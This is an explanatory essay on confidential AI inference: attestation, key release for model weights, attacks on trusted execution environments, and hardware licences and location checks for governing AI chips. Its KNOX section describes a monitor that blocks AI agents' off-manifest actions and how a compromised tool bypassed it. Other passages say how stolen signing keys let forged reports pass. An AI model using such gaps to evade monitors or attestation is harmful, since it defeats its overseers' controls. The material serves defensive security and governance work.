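A TPM records what a machine loaded but doesn't protect its memory. An administrator could boot the approved kernel, log in as root and copy the weights out of vLLM's memory without changing any boot measurement. Encrypting the weights on disk would not prevent this, because vLLM has to decrypt them to use them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes them as too immature for the scale and speed that AI services need.

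A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses the processor to close this gap. According to Anthropic, even the operating system's kernel can't read the protected memory, and the hardware disables debugging features such as breakpoints inside the TEE. Intel's older version, SGX, protects a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, so software like vLLM can run with few changes. The host's software can start and stop this confidential virtual machine but can't read its memory.

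When the host creates a virtual machine, the processor hashes the machine's initial memory and includes the hash in a signed report. TDX also has registers for later measurements, which are extended in the same way as PCRs.

This protects the company from someone with root access on the host. Anyone with root access inside the virtual machine can still read everything there, so the approved image should have no administrator login.

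In Kubernetes, the Confidential Containers project runs pods inside such virtual machines. Imamura explains how a verifier can use the hardware's signed report to check a particular container. The launch measurement identifies the software that starts containers and enforces a policy. A separate field in the report holds the hash of that policy, and the policy lists the digests of the permitted container images. The verifier compares all three with its reference values. If the company's policy permits only one vLLM image, the host's administrator can't start a modified copy of vLLM in the virtual machine without changing the report.

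Most of the computing happens on GPUs, which need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a mode on NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs that encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs that share a model. The GPU produces its own attestation report, which a verifier has to check along with the processor's. Otherwise, the verifier might approve a well-protected virtual machine connected to a GPU that the host can read.

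### Why a boot measurement does not identify the model

A launch measurement doesn't cover model weights that are loaded after launch. Two confidential virtual machines that start from the same image therefore have the same measurement, even if one loads the approved model and the other loads the employee's non-commercial variant. Attesting the vLLM container doesn't distinguish them either, since the same unmodified container can serve both models.

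The company can include the weights in the evidence in several ways. It could put them on a dm-verity disk and include the disk's root hash in the measured start-up settings. It could have the virtual machine's kernel log the hash of each file with IMA. Or the model server could hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the signed report, as Imamura suggests for a server whose code is public. The verifier can trust this hash because it has already identified the program that computed it. The evidence needs to cover prompt templates and adapters in the same way.

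Each method adds work, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* notes that not all deployments do it today. A supplier's claim that its AI service is "attested" may therefore cover only the operating system and the serving engine. A customer should ask which measurement would change if the supplier switched to a smaller model.

### Releasing a key to an approved machine

Suppose the company has fine-tuned its public model on past support conversations. The new weights may reveal customers' details, so the company wants to keep them secret from the administrator of the rented machines. Its security team encrypts the weights, puts them in ordinary storage and keeps the key on a key broker, a server that releases secrets according to a policy. The team runs the broker outside the cluster. Red Hat (2026) describes Trustee, an open-source project that combines such a broker with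 a verifier.

When a new copy of the service starts, key release works as follows:

1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine from the approved image, which downloads the encrypted weights. The administrator can copy them but can't read them.
2. The virtual machine asks for the model's key, and the broker replies with a nonce.
3. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair. It sends the broker signed reports from the processor and the GPU, which cover the nonce and the temporary public key.
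4. The verifier checks the reports against the policy. It might require a genuine TDX processor with current firmware, a GPU in confidential mode, the approved image, and one version of vLLM with fixed start-up settings.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, compares their hash with the approved value and starts vLLM.

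The temporary key prevents a relay attack, in which an administrator forwards a genuine report from an approved virtual machine, intercepts the broker's reply and uses the released key elsewhere.

If the administrator replaces vLLM with a version that writes the weights to an unencrypted disk, the measurements no longer match and the broker withholds the key. The modified program may start, but it cannot decrypt the weights. According to NVIDIA's setup guide, Trustee by default denies requests from any client without valid TEE evidence. Alibaba Cloud documents a similar sequence for vLLM, in which Trustee checks both the TDX processor and the GPU before it sends the model's key to the pod.

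The host's administrator can no longer read the weights on disk or in memory, or attach a debugger to vLLM. Nor can the administrator turn off a check inside the virtual machine and still get the key. The support team's conversations get the same protection if their encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine. If it ends at an ordinary gateway on the host, the administrator can read the conversations there. Alibaba Cloud's design avoids this with a program on the user's computer that opens a secure channel to the cluster.

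The administrator can still shut the service down or delete the encrypted files. If they obtain a valid user token, they can also send requests to the model like any other user.

Whoever can edit the broker's policy and reference values now controls the rule. If the same administrator runs the broker, they can approve their own modified image, and the check is again advisory for them. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* assigns the verifier, the reference values and the release of keys to separate components. It also calls for logging each request with the policy version, and for reporting a refusal separately from a failure in one of the broker's dependencies. The check fails closed during such a failure, so new copies of the deployed service can't start.

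### No hold over public weights

Key release would not restrict use of the original model, because its weights are available unencrypted on a public hub. An administrator who wants to use it outside the support team's service can download it and run it on any machine with enough memory, without a key from a broker. The same is true of the employee's non-commercial variant, and of secret weights once an unencrypted copy leaks.

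For a public model, the company can withhold credentials instead. The broker could give the password for the customer database, or the certificate that the support team's software requires, only to an approved virtual machine running the approved model. Someone could still start a different model, but it couldn't look up customers or pass as the company's service.

Developers who have never published their weights have much more to gain. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a provider that supplies an encrypted model to run on a customer's machines. The provider sets the policy for the key and the approved measurements but has no access to the customer's data, and the customer never gets the unencrypted weights. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes this as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

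### Encrypted models in KServe

KServe already supports part of this. Kliukovkin reports that the project has merged code for confidential serving into its download helper. The helper detects models encrypted in JWE, a standard format for encrypted data, and decrypts them inside a TEE. It works with models in ordinary storage such as an Amazon S3 folder, so a company doesn't have to repackage them as container images.

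The helper also has to write the decrypted weights to a folder inside the protected area, because root could read them on the node's ordinary disk. Image volumes bypass the helper, so they don't get this feature. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes another route for models packaged as images, in which the protected machine may fetch the encrypted image and receive its key only after both sides have attested to each other.

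KServe merged encryption before the integrity check that Kliukovkin proposed. He points out that encryption limits who can read a model but doesn't show that it is the approved one. If someone rolled the model back to an older version encrypted with the same key, that version would decrypt without an error, but the hash comparison in step 6 would detect the change.

### Attesting to more than a hash

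A customer of a secret model can confirm that its hash matches the developer's reference value, but can't examine the model or tell from the hash how it behaves. To address this, Imamura proposed *Attestable Audit* in October 2026. An auditing program runs inside a TEE, examines secret code or weights, and produces a signed certificate with their hash and the audit's settings and results. Anyone can inspect the auditing program, but it never discloses the code or weights.

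Software needs a second certificate because customers run a program built from the source code. A build program in a TEE certifies that source code with a given hash produced a program with a given measurement. The customer checks that both certificates contain the same source hash and that the running machine reports the program measurement in the second certificate. A language model doesn't need to be built, so one certificate could tie the hash of its weights to, say, a score on a test of resistance to malicious instructions.

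The customer still has to decide which audits to accept. Imamura notes that a developer could run many audits and show only the favorable ones, so customers should specify the audit in advance. The audit tools must also work correctly, or the TEE will certify a wrong result.

The prototype is much smaller than the proposal. Inside an SGX enclave, one program checks a Python script's syntax and another, Bandit, looks for common security faults. The prototype then produces a valid signed report that includes the script's hash and the results. It doesn't audit a language model, which would need a confidential GPU, and it covers only the production of certificates.

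An audit before deployment doesn't record what the model does afterwards. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) is a design for a regulatory sandbox meant to record this for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision before release.

Before the agent starts, a planning model turns the user's request into a manifest of the expected tool calls, the permitted system calls (requests to the kernel) and the privacy laws that apply. A reference monitor inside a TDX virtual machine compares each action with the manifest and blocks any that don't match. It records every action and decision in a chain of hashes that grows much like a PCR, and one hardware-signed report covers the end of the chain. The evidence also includes hashes of the models' weights,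 so a regulator can confirm which models ran.

Duddu and colleagues tested a prototype on a TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, using 400 test cases and simulated versions of 40 applications such as Gmail. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the manifest and allowed every one that matched, as an exact comparison should. The simulated tools returned only placeholder answers, whereas in real work the right next step often depends on what a tool returns. Duddu and colleagues accept that blocking harmless departures may make an agent less useful.

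Privacy rules can't be checked by comparing hashes, so another language model judges whether each disclosure is lawful:

| Model acting as the agent | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The attestation proves that this judge ran and what it decided, including when it let through nearly a fifth of Gemma's unlawful disclosures.

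The evidence for system calls also has a gap. In a separate set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped only 74% of forbidden actions, because a compromised tool can call the kernel without going through the monitor. Filters in the kernel stopped the rest. But the TDX report doesn't directly show that the machine installed those filters, so a regulator can't confirm from the report alone that they were active. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding the filters to a TDX register but leave this to future work.

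The hardware report took about 4 milliseconds per run, and all the checks together added less than 1% to the running time. That figure doesn't include the overhead of running the models inside a TEE.

### What confidential inference costs

Recent measurements of the overhead of confidential GPU computing differ widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared the same kind of rented machine with and without protection. Asad and Grunseid did the same with up to eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs in one server.

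| Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One B200, well configured | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| B200s with unsuitable software settings or workloads | 30–40% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1% for the two H100 tests, but they divide the difference by the lower, protected speed. Compared with the normal speed, the drops are the 15.0% and 17.5% in the table. Their percentages equal the extra capacity a company would need to make up the loss. Users also waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first word of an answer. As load increased, the protected Qwen model stopped getting faster at about 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected one kept improving until about 40.

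Asad and Grunseid trace most of the slowdown to communication between the processor and the GPU. Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, the protected machine takes about 12 microseconds longer. Their test program did this 181 times for each step of text generation, and protection raised the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. The 12-microsecond delays explain about 2,200 of the 3,700 extra microseconds. When the program bundled the whole step into one recorded submission, protection raised the time by only 4%, from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

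This may explain much of the difference between the two studies, but Wang and colleagues did not measure where their slowdown came from, and the older GPU could also be a cause. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but they also report the bad results and how to reproduce them. The hypothetical company should probably plan for a loss of 15% to 20%, though careful tuning may reduce it.

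Neither study includes the time attestation takes. Loading the model also takes longer, because encrypted transfers to one B200 run at about 10 GB per second. At that speed, loading the company's 140 GB model, which would fit on a single B200, takes at least 14 seconds, a short time compared with a 39-minute download.

### Physical attacks

Researchers have broken these protections several times since 2025, mostly with physical access to the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two of the attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Both require an attacker to install a device between the processor and its memory, and both can extract secrets from the protected area. The weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory, so a full fix needs new hardware.

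TEE.fail has the more serious consequences. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, worked only with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works against current servers with TDX or SEV-SNP. The researchers could extract the keys that sign attestation reports, with equipment that cost less than $1,000 according to Imamura. Someone with such a key can forge a report for an unprotected machine, and the company's broker would accept the report and send the model's key. NVIDIA's GPU attestation fails as well, because it relies on the confidential virtual machine.

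The manufacturers replied that they do not claim their products resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about a related attack. AMD has made an exception for at least one flaw that requires physical access and could let an attacker run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates for this flaw from December 2025.

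The replies are consistent with the published threat models, but customers buy these products mainly for protection from a cloud provider, which has physical possession of the servers.

Much depends on who has physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* argues that servers in a guarded data centre are harder to attack, and Imamura recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side. The company's remote administrator can't install anything on the memory connection, but the data centre's owner can, so the company relies on the owner's guards, contracts and reputation.

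An attacker who steals a signing key can forge reports from anywhere. The company could therefore have its broker accept reports only from the machines it rents, rather than from any genuine Intel processor. An attacker would then have to extract a key from one of those machines.

### Vendors, revocation and flaws in approved software

In 2026, researchers described Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's SEV-SNP that a malicious cloud host could exploit with software alone, without physical access. SEV-SNP is meant to protect virtual machines from whoever controls the host. According to Tom's Hardware, the flaw gave the host full access to the memory of protected virtual machines and let it forge attestation reports. The researchers reported a 100% success rate.

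*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* therefore acknowledges that attestation mostly shifts trust rather than removing it. The company no longer has to trust the host's administrator, but it does have to trust the manufacturer's design, firmware and signing keys. Someone who stole those keys, or a government that compelled the manufacturer to help, could make a machine that isn't genuine pass attestation, and the verifier would have no way to tell.

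Manufacturers can repair some flaws with new firmware and then revoke the old version, so that verifiers reject reports from machines that still run it. The company has to make sure that the data centre installs the new firmware before its verifier starts using the updated list of revoked versions. If the firmware is installed late, the company's machines will fail attestation and replacement copies of the service won't start. Certificates from Imamura's auditor would also fail if they came from a machine with the revoked firmware, so the developer would have to rerun the audit.

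Revocation doesn't take back a key that has already been released. A virtual machine that received the model's key yesterday still has the weights in memory, and an attacker who obtained them through the flaw keeps them. The company can encrypt the next version with a new key and restart its services, but it can only hope that nobody copied the old version.

Software can also be faulty even if its measurement is correct. A vLLM release that runs a model's custom code despite `trust_remote_code=False` has the same hash on every machine, and a verifier configured to accept this release will approve it. Any malicious code in the model then runs inside the protected area, next to the decrypted weights. The memory protection also prevents monitoring software on the host from looking inside. When developers disclose such a flaw, the company has to remove the old release from its reference values,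 or an administrator could deliberately start it and still receive the key.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that tries to detect some of these failures as they happen. The paper points out that existing systems attest to a snapshot of the initial state, so an attacker who exploits a flaw later can replace the weights or redirect requests to a weaker model without affecting the report. EVOLVE rewrites a program so that its indirect function calls and nearly all its writes to memory go through a small monitor. The monitor records any violation, and the hardware then signs a report that covers the input, the output and whether the requested operation ran without a violation.

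On a TDX machine, EVOLVE made requests take 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. These programs are much smaller than vLLM and run directly on the virtual machine's firmware, whereas vLLM needs Linux, Python and a GPU. For now, the company's best protection against flaws in approved software is to put as little of it as possible inside the virtual machine and to update it quickly.

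## Chips that enforce rules against their owner

Key release constrains a data centre's administrator but not its owner, whom several other proposals would also bind. A government that allows a firm to export AI chips may want them to stay in the country that bought them, and two rival states may want assurance that neither is training models above an agreed size. Chipmakers could also have commercial reasons to restrict how their chips are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some customers have connected large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

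Software checks are weak against a chip's owner, even inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), because the owner can attack the hardware undisturbed for months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also notes that a TEE makes it harder to falsify the record of a job but can't stop the owner from running other software without the checks. Key release solves this when someone else controls the model, because only approved software gets the key to decrypt the weights. But an owner who brings their own model doesn't need a key, so the rules can only be enforced by stopping the chip from computing.

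### A licence that the chip reads

An operating licence lets a chip work for a limited time or up to a limited amount. It is a small signed file, unrelated to the copyright licences on model cards. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, it works roughly as follows:

1. A licence provider, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, writes a file with the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance, and signs it with a secret key.
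2. The owner loads the file. The chip verifies the signature with a public key in memory that nobody can change. It also checks that the ID is its own and that the licence number is higher than the last one it accepted.
3. A meter in the chip reduces the allowance as the chip works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence.

The ID prevents an owner from sharing one licence among many chips, and the licence number prevents them from loading the same licence twice. The chip also has to keep the last licence number and the remaining allowance when someone cuts the power.

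The meter could count hours, energy, data transfers or clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Cycles are fairly easy to count and give a rough measure of how much a chip has computed. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second completes about 3.9 × 10^15 in 30 days. But an allowance in cycles presumably doesn't shrink while the chip is switched off, so a smuggler could save it for later. An expiry date avoids this, although the chip then needs a clock that its owner can't set back.

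Intel already sells a milder version called Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

### Refusing renewal instead of sending a stop signal

If a regulator discovers that a buyer has resold 1,000 chips to a banned country, it could send the chips a signed command to stop. But the new owner controls the network and can block the command, so the chips keep working. If the chips need licences to run, blocking messages also blocks renewals, and the chips stop when their allowance runs out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers refusing renewal the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

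The drawback is that with 90-day licences, the resold chips could work for up to 90 more days. One-day licences would shorten the delay, but an outage at the licence provider would then stop every honest owner's chips within a day. The chips don't need a permanent internet connection, since someone can carry the licence file into an isolated data centre.

### Fixed rules and case-by-case permission

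Petrie and colleagues propose a broader system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that goes in or out. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can also permanently disable the chip.

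The same hardware could serve quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | The owner chooses what to prove | Proof that training a model took less than a stated amount of computation |
| Binding commitment | The owner, who then can't withdraw for a fixed period | A promise not to train larger models this year |
| Fixed ruleset | Whoever can sign updates, for all chips alike | No training above a limit without a safety test |
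| Operating licence | An authority, chip by chip | Renewal only after the owner passes an audit |

A fixed ruleset makes it hard for the people who write the rules to single out one company, but the rules can depend only on information available to the guarantee processor. An authority that issues licences can also consider a failed inspection or a report of smuggling, but it could use that discretion to refuse a licence to a political opponent.

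### What exists in 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware, a different set from the twenty in *Beyond Training*. These are the ones closest to an operating licence:

| Mechanism | Rating, April 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Chips that can prove their identity |
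| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Counters meant for debugging |
| Off-switch in the chip | Requires R&D | Published designs; Intel's feature licences |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Published designs |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |

The ratings come from published literature, not tests, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Nvidia's H100 can already count its own calculations, but its counters are accessible through firmware and would be weak against an owner who wants to falsify them.

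One off-switch design would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block would disable an essential part of the chip if there were no valid licence. 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari suspects that each block would need more than 40,000 once it includes protection against tampering. Another design, from the research organisation RAND, would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal performance, so a one-day job would take more than three months.

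*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. These measurements could help identify what kind of job is running, but the prototype is far from a complete FlexHEG system.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are closer to use. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with H100 chips. Ansari cites an estimate that a network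 of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

An owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away, and a regulator can treat such a chip as missing. It is a bigger problem if the owner uses a direct private line to reply faster, because servers may estimate distance from the typical delays of indirect internet routes, and the chip will then seem closer than it is. Relying only on the speed of light prevents this but gives a rougher location, which may not show which side of a border the chip is on. The check also locates only the secret key, so it fails if the owner can copy it to a device elsewhere.

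A location check can't enforce a location rule by itself. The chip would also have to restrict itself when it can't confirm that it is in a permitted place. Whoever runs the landmark servers could then disable chips by not answering them.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would legally require chipmakers to guard against smuggling. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. Accounts of that version differ. According to a congressional summary cited in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Commerce Department would have to implement location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, accepts existing security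 practices, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements. Both accounts could be right if the bill requires chipmakers to verify locations but leaves the method open.

By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, which the Trump administration had not endorsed, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill, with minimal changes. Congress had yet to pass that bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) says the measures before Congress include location trackers on some chips. If the final text is as flexible as the March version that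 ZDNet Korea describes, a chipmaker could comply without building anything into the chip that restricts its owner.

### Other chips, and the case for verification

An owner who wants to break the rules can use chips that don't enforce them. Petrie and colleagues accept that some computing power will always fall outside such a system, so they target only the largest AI projects. The hypothetical company's model needs only a handful of GPUs, far below that scale. Key release could at least keep developers' secret models on approved chips.

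Verification has the same gap, because approved chips can't reveal a hidden data centre full of other chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task into checking that declared uses follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. To do both, they would combine evidence from chips and attached monitoring devices with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They expect that the technical methods could still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

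Verification requires less of the hardware than enforcement does. If inspectors can see that someone has opened an enclosure, they can stop trusting reports from the hardware inside. A chip that enforces a rule has to disable itself before an intruder gets past the check, and a false alarm may destroy a working GPU. At one false alarm per 10,000 chips a month, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose ten GPUs a month. Ansari argues that tampering only has to cost most owners more than compliance would, and leave evidence when a state attempts it.

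A state would find it easier to plant a weakness at the factory than to open thousands of chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose testing random samples of chips. If a state has altered 1,000 chips, inspectors who test one chip in every 1,000 have a 63% chance of testing at least one altered chip.

Aarne and Petrie also think that agreements based on verification may be more stable than those enforced by chips. If one state secretly finds a way around an enforced ruleset, its rivals' chips stay restricted until they do the same. Under verification alone, the rivals can respond as soon as they detect the violation. In a simple model, even a 10% risk of catastrophe from an AI race could be enough to keep two rivals in an agreement. This assumes that winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance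 of power, and that whoever breaks the agreement first has at most a 75% chance of winning. These numbers are illustrative, and the argument that verification allows a quicker response is more convincing than the model.

Verification works only if someone can punish the violator. Petrie and colleagues note that terrorists may not care about punishment and powerful states may be able to resist it. A regulator can fine a company in its own country, so proof of a violation may be enough there. The case for an off-switch is strongest for smuggled chips, because the regulator can't punish their new owner.

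### Who holds the signing keys

Anyone who can refuse licences can shut down other people's data centres. Ansari expects many countries to reject such a licensing system, especially while the United States dominates the supply of advanced chips. He points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off their reactors remotely.

One reply is to divide the power among several governments, with an effect that depends on how many signatures a licence needs. If a chip needs k of n possible signatures, n − k + 1 refusals disable it. If all five of five governments must sign, any one of them can shut the chip down. If only one must sign, all five have to refuse, which protects the owner but also lets a single friendly government keep a smuggled chip running. Requiring three signatures is a compromise, since three refusals would then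 disable the chip. Ansari knows of no detailed design for sharing this authority.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a guaranteed minimum of use without a licence, for chips in small clusters with slow outside connections or chips running models that an authority has permanently approved. The hypothetical company's service might qualify. But it would be hard to make owners install changes to this minimum, so a loophole in it could last as long as the chips.

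### Old hardware and hidden purposes

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the new hardware to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the transition would end between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. Older chips would remain useful for longer to companies that only run models.

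A faster option would be a firmware update, in which the manufacturer could change the software built into existing chips so that they need occasional authorisation. This would rely on the chips' existing protection. Another option is to replace the network card, which many AI servers allow, with one that monitors traffic between chips. Both would probably be easier to bypass than a purpose-built chip.

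Newer hardware would not help enforce rules about what a model may be used for. A chip can count calculations and could confirm which model it is running, but it has no more information than a gateway about what people do with the answers. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for security flaws in software, whose user may want to repair the flaws or exploit them. A licence provider could refuse renewal after an auditor discovers that a company is using a non-commercial model to serve paying customers, but the chip would not help the auditor discover this.
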